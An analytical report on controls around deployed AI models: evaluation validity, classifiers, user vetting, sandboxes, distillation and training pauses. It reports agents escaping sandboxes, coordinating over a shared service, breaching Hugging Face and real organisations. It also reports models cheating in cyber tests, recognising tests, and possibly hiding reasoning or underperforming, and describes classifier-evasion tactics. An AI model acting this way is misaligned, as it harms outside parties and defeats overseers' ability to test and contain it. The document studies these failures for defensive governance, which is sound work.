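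Other companies' models also exceed their limits. AISI reported in July that every model it tested tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal.

### Models that recognise tests

All these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. AISI calls this the main limitation of its simulation. A model that recognises the simulation might attack more freely because nothing in it is real, or hold back because it expects to be watched.

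If a model holds back, improvement from one version to the next becomes hard to measure. Suppose it would break a rule in a fraction u of real cases, recognises a fraction q of its tests, and always behaves well when it does. Testers then observe a rate of

(1 − q) × u.

If a model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test but unsafely in 10% of other cases, and it recognises half of its tests, testers will observe unsafe behaviour in 5% of them. If the next version has the same tendency but recognises 90% of its tests, they will observe 1% and may wrongly report a fivefold improvement.

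Apollo, an outside evaluator quoted by Transformer, drew a similar conclusion from its own tests of Astra. The model recognised tests so often that Apollo did not regard its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment. OpenAI concedes that it would probably not notice if the model covertly underperformed on purpose. The problem may be growing, since OpenAI's summary of GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognises tests than GPT-6 Astra showed. thezvi argues that if tests become more misleading with each version, unchanged scores mean that developers are losing ground.

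One of OpenAI's replies is that it built two of the tests in the table, the blocked command and the warnings, after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have learned the right answers to them. This is a good reply to the worry that the model memorised answers from its training, but a new test can still be recognisable as a test.

OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work is a better answer, because realistic tasks should be harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks based on its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and the misbehaviour generally came from overeagerness and from reading instructions too permissively. However, the flags depended on judging the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there,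 so some of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning. OpenAI says its evidence of Astra evading such monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. That makes spontaneous concealment less likely but doesn't rule it out.

AISI obtained some evidence from outside a simulation by accident. In 2026 it ran seven models on two practice networks, 122 runs in all, to compare the networks. During this routine test, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI. Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that AISI cannot tell whether the agents recognised that they were dealing with the real world or treated it as part of a fictional exercise. The incident shows that agents can overstep outside simulations, but not how they behave when they know the consequences are real. AISI has since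 begun to tighten internet controls and redesign its tests, while trying to keep them realistic enough to be informative.

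## Checks and access limits around a deployed system

AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for its simulation, but customers use GPT-6 Astra with those classifiers running. These classifiers are separate programs that score text for danger and can block it. Companies also check who their customers are, watch accounts for misuse, and limit the tools, files and networks that an agent can reach. All of these constraints are outside the weights, so a company can change them without retraining the model and vary them by customer, but they work only while somebody runs them.

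### One request, step by step

Suppose a virologist at a small vaccine company asks a hosted AI agent to find recent papers on why influenza vaccines lose their effect, and to compare the results with a spreadsheet of her own. A provider that used all the common checks would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. The provider identifies her account, looks up which models she may use, and checks that she is within her limits. Anthropic lets customers in its lowest paid tier send 50 requests a minute and those in its fourth tier 4,000, according to Ansari.
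2. A classifier scores her question. If the score is too high, the service refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model.
3. As the model writes, a classifier scores the growing answer and can cut it off partway.
4. The agent requests a tool, such as a web search. Software outside the model compares the request with a list of permitted actions. It might let the agent read the spreadsheet but require the virologist's approval before the agent changes it.
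5. The tool runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains only what the task needs.
6. The provider logs the exchange and looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. Its staff can slow, suspend or close an account.

The permission check and the sandbox work the same way whether a bad action starts with the user, the model or a prompt injection.

Providers divide the work of filtering between themselves and their customers in different ways. Ansari found that Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of harmful content, and Anthropic applies its own rules on its servers. OpenAI runs some classifiers itself and also offers a free moderation service, which works only if the deployer calls it. A law that simply required "output filtering" would therefore require quite different things of each company's customers.

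### Classifiers and what they cost

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described the company's first system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a "constitution" that defined harmful and acceptable content on a subject, and used it to generate training examples. They then trained one classifier on these examples to check users' prompts and another to check the model's answers. When a new threat appears, the developer can amend the constitution and retrain the classifiers, which are much smaller than the model itself.

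This system refused 0.38% of real queries and added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that both problems limited its use. They also found a weakness in scoring questions and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request among harmless text, or get the model to give an answer that looked innocent without the question. These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

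The Anthropic team therefore built a classifier that scores the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the older pair. To reduce this, they added a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity the model already produces as it writes. The probe checks every exchange with almost no extra compute and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to the full classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

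The table compares the designs. In the table, a "serious flaw" means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Compute, with the older design as 100 | Serious flaws found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
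| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the best-supported result. If the older design still added 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the newest one would add about 0.8%. The fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's effect, because the team's own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

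The evidence for better protection is weaker. Finding one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts does not prove improvement, because the two-classifier design's rate would produce 1.7 on average. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that could extract detailed answers to all eight questions. But the two-classifier design had also passed that test, and expert attackers outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. All the authors work at Anthropic, although outsiders did much of the attacking.

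A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000. This rate includes correct refusals, so the system wrongly refuses at most that share of queries across all users. However, the refusals are spread unevenly. If one query in a hundred concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those, the system would refuse 5% of biology queries.

Anthropic used a gentler response when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. The service passes some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). The user still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. Anthropic said that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours (Claims Journal, 2026).

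Secondary reports on how often these diversions happen are less reliable than a published study. Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports them in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covers more subjects than the weapons classifiers do and counts whole sessions instead of single queries. IntuitionLabs reports that an August update cut diversions in biology by about 85%. Either most of the earlier diversions were unnecessary or Anthropic decided to accept more risk, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

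### Checking the user

Some requests contain little that would help a classifier distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask how to exploit a flaw in a program, and the right answer depends on who is asking. Developers have therefore begun to vet users and relax the safeguards for those they approve. In the earlier comparison of p × H and (1 − p) × B, p is the fraction of users who would misuse the capability. Vetting is meant to make p much smaller among approved users.

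OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for security work, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Since August its Daybreak programme has had two levels. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* explains that Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware, while Daybreak Red also covers offensive tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses fewer requests from members at both levels, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does so only for Red members. Access to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's help page.

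Anthropic combined vetting with staged release, in which a few users get a model before everyone else. When it first previewed its Mythos models, it said that wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It later released Fable 5 to the public, while Mythos 5 stayed with selected organisations. The company now offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, and security teams can apply for its advanced cyber capabilities through a verification programme. Approved users may still face some restrictions. According to Devtake, Anthropic's planned programme for biomedical researchers would lift the restrictions on biology but keep those on hacking.

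Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 on Google's servers, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation may download the weights. This restriction protects Google's commercial interests at least as much as it screens out dangerous users. Google Cloud customers must also accept special terms before using certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Ansari notes that Google has procedures for revoking that access.

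Critics object that this lets AI companies decide who may defend themselves well. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers" because a security firm's success now depends partly on which models it can get. But treating everyone alike also hurts defenders. The leading models had frequently refused requests from many of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Published criteria and a right of appeal would answer much of the objection, though a company would still write the criteria.

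### Tiered access to biological tools

Carter and Butchello (2026) propose criteria for access to finished biological AI tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for NTI. Biosecurity Data Levels, by contrast, cover the data used to train such tools. Carter and Butchello sort tools into four levels of risk and set less strict criteria for people who use a tool through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to the provider's server without obtaining the model.

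| Risk level and example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low: a general model of proteins or genomes, untested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium: designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
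| 4, high: trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The provider would check basic legitimacy by confirming a person's email address or phone number and their affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, it would also verify the person's identity, perhaps by video call, and look for publications or other links to science. For a specific project, it would ask for evidence, such as a grant document, or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

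The lower bar for API users makes sense given the filtering experiments. Anyone with the weights of a filtered protein model can cheaply restore the missing knowledge, but an API user can do so only if the provider allows fine-tuning, and the provider can then screen the data they submit. The provider can also notice unusual numbers or patterns of requests.

Affiliation checks favour established universities over new or poor institutions, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello therefore want flexible criteria, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person to make the decisions. An API can also widen access, because its users don't need their own powerful computers or the expertise to run the model. A small research group may struggle to run such checks for years as its staff come and go, so Carter and Butchello recommend that shared platforms run them. The checks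 offer little protection against a respected scientist who means harm, even on a well-run platform.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of containment

Limits on an agent's access work only if the agent cannot find a flaw in them. OpenAI's agents found several such flaws in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. According to its technical report, each run was meant to have its own sandbox, cut off from the public internet and the company's other systems. Agents were supposed to install software only through an internal service that OpenAI hosted, and to have no contact with agents working on other tasks.

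During training in May, agents began using that service to leave each other messages, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the network, but the responders advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity caused the service to fail on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

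Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. They obtained credentials and some private data. Other agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI detected that activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation, about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had used the message board. Some agents refused to take part, and others objected but went ahead after another agent told them to.

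OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) connects the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given the agents far more room to reason than its customers get.

OpenAI ran the test without many of its usual checks, partly to measure what the models could do without them. It left out the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that it uses for customers, and it did not monitor the agents' chains of thought. In preliminary experiments afterwards, customer settings cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be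 generous, because the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

The main changes were these:

- OpenAI is moving high-risk code into stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network control, so that one failure does not open a path to the internet.
- It is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.
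- It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
- If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last change is probably the most important for cases like that of 27 June, because uncertainty is now a reason to stop. The incident is strong evidence that a capable agent can use a permitted service to escape, and that developers need to contain a model during training and testing as well as after release. It gives little indication of how often a customer's agent would escape, because so many safeguards were off.

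### How many of these checks are ready

Ansari's *Beyond Training* lists 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use. Six monitor what a system does, for example by counting each customer's requests. Seven verify claims about the system, such as which model produced an answer. The other seven enforce limits, using tools such as output filters, sandboxes and the power to suspend an account.

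He rated 15 of the 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as needing research and development, and one as speculative. "Currently deployable" means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially, not that the mechanism resists attack or that a regulator could rely on it. For example, inspecting a model's chain of thought counts as deployable because companies sell access to some form of it, even though the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

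The ratings also rest largely on one person's judgement. Ansari rated all 20, and a second rater checked a random seven and agreed on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, chain-of-thought inspection and cryptographic signing of an agent's tool calls. Both are among the 15, so the second rater's ratings would reduce that count to 13. Ansari reports an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The score falls to 0.53 if one-step differences count as full disagreements, and seven items are too few for either figure to be reliable.

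His analysis of who each mechanism can stop is more useful than the total. He judged 13 of the 20 adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a state-level user. None was adequate against a state that deploys a model itself. Such a state can run the model on its own computers, outside the provider's accounts, filters and logs. Only three mechanisms gave even partial protection in that case: sealed hardware that proves which model is running, signed tool calls, and rate limits.

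### When the weights are public

These checks disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, as the Apertus team did. The usual answer is that developers should keep dangerous models on their own servers, as Carter and Butchello recommend for the riskier biological tools. This works until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and OpenAI expects open-source models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Hosted access may therefore provide temporary rather than lasting protection for any given capability.

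Checks outside the weights can still work after fine-tuning. If a customer runs the fine-tuned model on the provider's platform, the provider can keep its separate classifier, sandbox and power to suspend the account. Other companies' checks remain even after the weights are fully released. Firms that make DNA to order already vet customers who request sequences resembling a pathogen's, and they do so more strictly than Carter and Butchello would vet users of the riskiest software. Those checks apply whichever model helped design the sequence.

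### Watching the users

Most of these checks require a company to process what people ask AI systems, including questions about their illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished work. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unresolved whether privacy law permits monitoring in the detail that enforcement would need.

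Vetted users may give up the most privacy. They have to prove their identity, and Devtake quotes Anthropic as saying that it keeps prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI also normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but lets some approved customers opt out of storage. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI may limit those customers' access to its more permissive cyber models. A security consultant could therefore have to choose between using the best tool and keeping a promise not to share a client's weaknesses.

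Defenders of monitoring can reply that a classifier doesn't need a human to read the exchanges. The probe in Anthropic's system scores each exchange as it happens, and a provider could store only the few it flags. But some misuse becomes visible only across hundreds of innocent-looking requests, which a provider can't review once it has deleted them. Sealed hardware could in principle let software check a query without exposing it to the provider's staff. Ansari rates this as near-term, because the hardware exists but none of the four providers he studied offers it through its ordinary AI service. Until they do, a sensible compromise is to keep fuller records for the most dangerous capabilities and much less for everyday use.

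### Relying on the deployer

These checks also depend on the company running them wanting them to work. A deployer can loosen a filter to please customers, stop reading its logs, or switch off a safeguard for a test, as OpenAI did for defensible reasons. Good intentions don't guarantee that the checks will work, either. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

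Outside inspection is a partial remedy. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra belong to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They could check much of OpenAI's account of the incident, but they came after the harm and at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI defined the period that counted as the incident.

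Technical proof could reduce the need for trust between inspections. A provider might issue a certificate with each answer, proving which model produced the answer and that nobody had altered the record. Ansari found no company that does this and estimates that such certificates need five to ten years of research. For now, outsiders have to rely on a company's own records to check whether its classifiers were on when a model answered.

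## How the three placements depend on one another

Even if a deployer runs every check honestly, others can undo the protection those checks provide. Another company may release the weights of an equally capable model, or a customer may use the service's answers to train a competing one. Constraints on data and compute have similar weaknesses. A constraint in one place can sometimes replace a constraint in another, but more often it works only while the other is also working.

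### Filtering and the price of the missing data

Undoing a data filter costs less than $100 in chip time for the models tested so far, but only for someone who already has the missing data, as Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge. A filter can therefore fail years after a model is released. Suppose a developer publishes a filtered protein model this year, and three years later a laboratory posts a large dataset on how viruses spread. Everyone who kept a copy of the model can then fine-tune it on that data, and the developer can't recall the copies. The filter works only while everyone who has the data keeps it private, though this stops mattering once the model is too outdated to be worth fine-tuning.

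Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies already keep much of their data proprietary. She worries more about open tools and data, including those from universities. A training-data filter may therefore remain effective without a new law if it removes the kind of data companies keep secret, but it needs an access rule if it removes academic data. Guerra suggests large public programmes to produce data for curing diseases, with tiers of access for the datasets most open to misuse, which would put the rule in place before the data could spread.

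Access rules depend on developers in turn, since an approved company could publish the weights of a model it trained on restricted data. A filter can also fail without any leak. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body for developers of advanced AI, warns that a model may infer something dangerous by combining texts that look harmless.

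### Distillation

Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers. A rival can open accounts, send a large number of prompts, save the answers and fine-tune its own model on them. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and much of it is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The Forum also lists distillation as an experimental safeguard, because a developer could use it to make a model that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed to build a weapon.

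The 2026 dispute was about distillation without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The two larger campaigns focused on coding and tool use.

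This comes to roughly 700 exchanges per account. At 50 requests a minute, the limit in Anthropic's lowest paid tier, a customer could send that many in 15 minutes, so per-account limits would not have revealed the campaign. Anthropic says it found the pattern by comparing internet addresses, metadata and behaviour across accounts, and from other companies' reports of similar activity.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cyber defence agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and said the practice went back to at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*). They also alleged that companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers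 (National Herald, *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*). At the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The training step is cheap. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that each of 16 million exchanges gives 1,000 tokens of useful text. Fine-tuning a model the size of Apertus on all of it once would take

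6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP,

about a thousandth of the compute used to train Apertus. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, that is about $22,000 of chip time. A cluster of 750 H100s, roughly the limit in the American rule on rented chips, would finish in under eight hours. The rival still needs a pretrained model to start from, but it can download one. Chip controls can slow pretraining, but they hardly affect this step.

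China's Ministry of Commerce called the September allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, from the state-run Global Times). In July, Beijing had accused American companies of using Chinese examples to train their models. That month, researchers outside the dispute also objected to American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favoured export restrictions on China, so the company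 has a policy interest in the accusation.

The accusers make two claims, and the evidence for the first is stronger. It is plausible that somebody sent the prompts, because a company can count exchanges in its own logs, although outsiders can't check who controlled the accounts. It is much less certain that distillation explains the quality of the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector. At 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 150 million tokens, one hundred-thousandth of the text used to pretrain Apertus. This low number doesn't settle the question, because a small, well-chosen dataset can still matter a good deal in post-training.

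Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities will spread without protection. This argument is only partly convincing for weapons knowledge. If Claude refuses a question about a virus, the refusal contains no virology for a rival to copy, and a classifier that blocks an answer also keeps it out of the rival's training data. A rival can still copy the skills Claude offers every customer, such as writing code and operating tools. Those skills are dual-use, so unauthorised distillation is probably a bigger problem for controls on hacking than for controls on biological weapons. Whether the new model refuses dangerous requests then depends on how its own developer trains it.

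Distillation also makes limits on compute depend on limits on use. A state that restricts chips to keep a rival behind gains less if the rival can train its own model on answers bought from the leading one. The companies that sell those answers would have to help enforce the state's policy by finding out who their customers are.

### What survives when the weights are released

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks and logs. Data filtering still has an effect until someone restores the missing knowledge. Classifiers and data filtering are therefore not interchangeable, even when they perform equally well on a hosted model.

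According to Ansari, whether the outer checks survive when someone alters a model depends on what else that person controls. Tool permissions and sandboxes belong to the software that runs the model, so they survive unless that person also controls the software. A provider's separate classifier survives unless that person controls the whole platform. On a home computer, one person controls the model, the software and the platform.

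A developer that plans to release its weights has to decide before pretraining whether to filter the training data, because it can't add a strong filter afterwards. A developer that keeps its weights can rely more on outer checks, but a thief who stole the weights could run the model without those checks, as anyone could after a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards in models and the systems around them but not the security of the organisation itself, although several of those safeguards assume it.

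Outer checks also lose value once other developers release equally capable models. Maiwald and colleagues suggest this may keep happening within a few months of a frontier model's release. Limiting compute could keep the checks useful for longer by delaying those developers, but the delay would be short if the developers can catch up through distillation or more efficient training.

Ansari would fall back on chip controls for models that people run outside any commercial platform. These controls are a reasonable way to find large, unauthorised services, which need many processors, but they do little against one person running a single copy.

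### Stopping training because of a model's conduct

A model's behaviour can also give its developer a reason to stop training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained the following month in *Path to Astra*.

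In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks on which a model practises. According to Anadolu Agency, the company had disclosed a month earlier that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

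OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference involving tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had added further safeguards.

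These pauses partly answer the objection that nobody can recognise a dangerous model before training it. The developer holds back the next training run once it finds evidence of danger in its existing models. However, pausing training does not contain the model that prompted the pause. OpenAI's September pause also restricted the running of existing models, which its August pause did not.

A stopping rule is only as reliable as the observations that trigger it. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the rule never takes effect and nobody learns that it has failed. A real break-in is much harder to misread, but if developers wait for one, outsiders are harmed before the rule takes effect. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and acting late leaves society exposed. Stopping after a minor breach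 is a sensible compromise, provided that minor breaches usually come before major ones.

The developer also has to be willing to stop. In both months the companies judged their own models and set their own conditions for resuming, and their competitors were free to continue. A government requiring such a pause would have to confirm that the training run had ended, which it could do by inspecting the data centre or, eventually, by reading monitors on the chips. Tests of the model's behaviour would give the government its reason to act, and access to the hardware would let it enforce the decision.

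### When a control on use can replace a control on chips

Ansari compared his 20 controls on the use of AI with the 20 hardware controls in his companion paper and found close equivalents for nine. For example, a provider can count the tokens that each customer's requests produce, or consult billing records that show how much computing time the customer bought. Identity checks, limits on speed and the power to cut off a customer also exist in both forms.

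For these nine pairs he proposes a conditional rule. A regulator gets comparable coverage by acting on training alone or on inference alone if

1. the activity it wants to regulate happens mainly at the stage it has chosen, and
2. developers can shift only a limited amount of work between training and inference.

A state that wants to find customers who are building dangerous capabilities needs to check both training and inference when work moves easily between the two. Records of training runs would be enough if those capabilities came almost entirely from training, but a customer can train a smaller model and let it make thousands of attempts at each problem, which those records would not show. If the state looked only at inference, the customer could fine-tune the model so that it needed fewer attempts.

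Ansari concludes that hardware-based controls then matter more, because training and inference run on the same kinds of chips. Three of his 20 controls on use already depend on hardware. For example, a provider that promises to answer requests only from servers in one country needs a reliable way to verify where its chips are.

The rule is useful mainly as a warning. It sets no threshold for "limited" shifting, so a regulator can't use it to check whether the condition holds. Ansari's argument that inference can make up for training suggests the condition already fails for some advanced models. "Coverage" also means only that the regulator can observe or reach the activity, not that the regulator prevents harm.

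Seven of the 20 controls, including output filters, tool permissions and sandboxes, have no hardware equivalent. A meter on a chip counts the same operations whether an agent is repairing a server or breaking into one. The rule doesn't apply to these seven, and no amount of control over chips would replace them. Another control, mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, has a counterpart for training, but the two need such different methods that a regulator would have to pay for both.

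Many governments do not have this choice. Ansari cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues showing that large cloud data centres are concentrated in a few countries. Other governments have little influence over training and can mainly influence how people use AI within their borders.

### Whether layers multiply protection

Since every placement has gaps, many researchers recommend using several at once. The Frontier Model Forum makes this case for biological misuse. It sorts safeguards into five groups by function:

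- limiting what the model knows or can do, for example by filtering or unlearning;
- shaping how it responds, mainly by training it to refuse;
- detecting misuse and intervening;
- controlling who has access;
- helping governments and other organisations to defend themselves.

The Forum also sorts safeguards by whether they apply in the model, in the system around it, or in society. None of these groups includes limits on training compute, which is unsurprising in a brief about how developers can prevent misuse of their own models. In July 2025, every member company's safety framework included refusal training and automated monitoring, but only some included data filtering. Releasing a model's weights would therefore weaken or remove the safeguards that all the companies shared. Even fewer safeguards were available for specialised biological tools, because training them to refuse and monitoring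 their use existed only in theory.

The Forum argues that layers should have "uncorrelated failure modes", so that whatever defeats one doesn't also defeat the next. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a dangerous request has to get past three layers, each of which stops 90% of attempts. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

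Now suppose that 5% of the attempts come from people who hold the weights and face only one layer. The share becomes

(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

Six times as many attempts succeed, and about 84% of the successes come from the people with the weights. Further improvements to the hosted service would therefore hardly affect the overall risk. Adding a fourth equally strong layer there would reduce the overall success rate only to about 0.5%, while raising the one layer that still applies to people with the weights from 90% to 95% would reduce it to about 0.3%.

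Failures can also coincide when everyone faces all three layers. Suppose, in another invented example, that experts make 10% of the attempts and get past each layer 55% of the time, while beginners make the rest and get past each layer 5% of the time. Each layer tested by itself still stops 90% of attempts. But about 1.7% get through all three, 17 times the 0.1% expected from multiplying the three test results. Nearly all of those attempts come from experts, so multiplying would badly overestimate the protection against the people most able to do harm.

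Layers run by separate organisations may be less likely to fail together. Ansari found that Google applies its own classifier for images of child sexual abuse to pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models on its platform. Google also keeps prompts and answers for certain advanced models for 60 days, whatever the model's developer does. Anthropic can't switch off either measure, so both would stay in place if Anthropic made a mistake or changed its policy. But someone with stolen weights would avoid all of these layers at once.

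Real safeguards have no reliable effectiveness figure like 90%. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. Layers are still worth using, because even correlated layers usually stop more attempts than one does. Estimating how much they multiply protection requires evidence about the same attackers facing all of them.

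### Different barriers for different threats

RAND (2026) published a layered strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks in August. Its authors concentrated on the worst cases, at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, as Guerra, the lead author, discussed on a podcast from RAND (2026). They considered what different kinds of attacker could do at each step towards a weapon, and where a safeguard could get in the way. The strategy has nine measures:

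- three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models;
- one expands the screening of orders for biological materials and of the customers who place them;
- two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments;
- three deter attacks through early warning, identification of the attacker and a rapid response to outbreaks.

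At least four of the nine therefore act outside the AI system. None of these groups limits computing power, which is consistent with many biological tools being small.

RAND's main finding is that different barriers are needed to stop different actors. A lone person with little money or expertise may fail without access to materials or information. A state programme can often produce both, so the better hope is to make an attack more costly or more likely to be traced. Guerra told RAND that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state. This is a reasoned judgement about capabilities and motives that no experiment could test directly. Deterrence also does little against someone who doesn't expect to survive or doesn't care about being caught.

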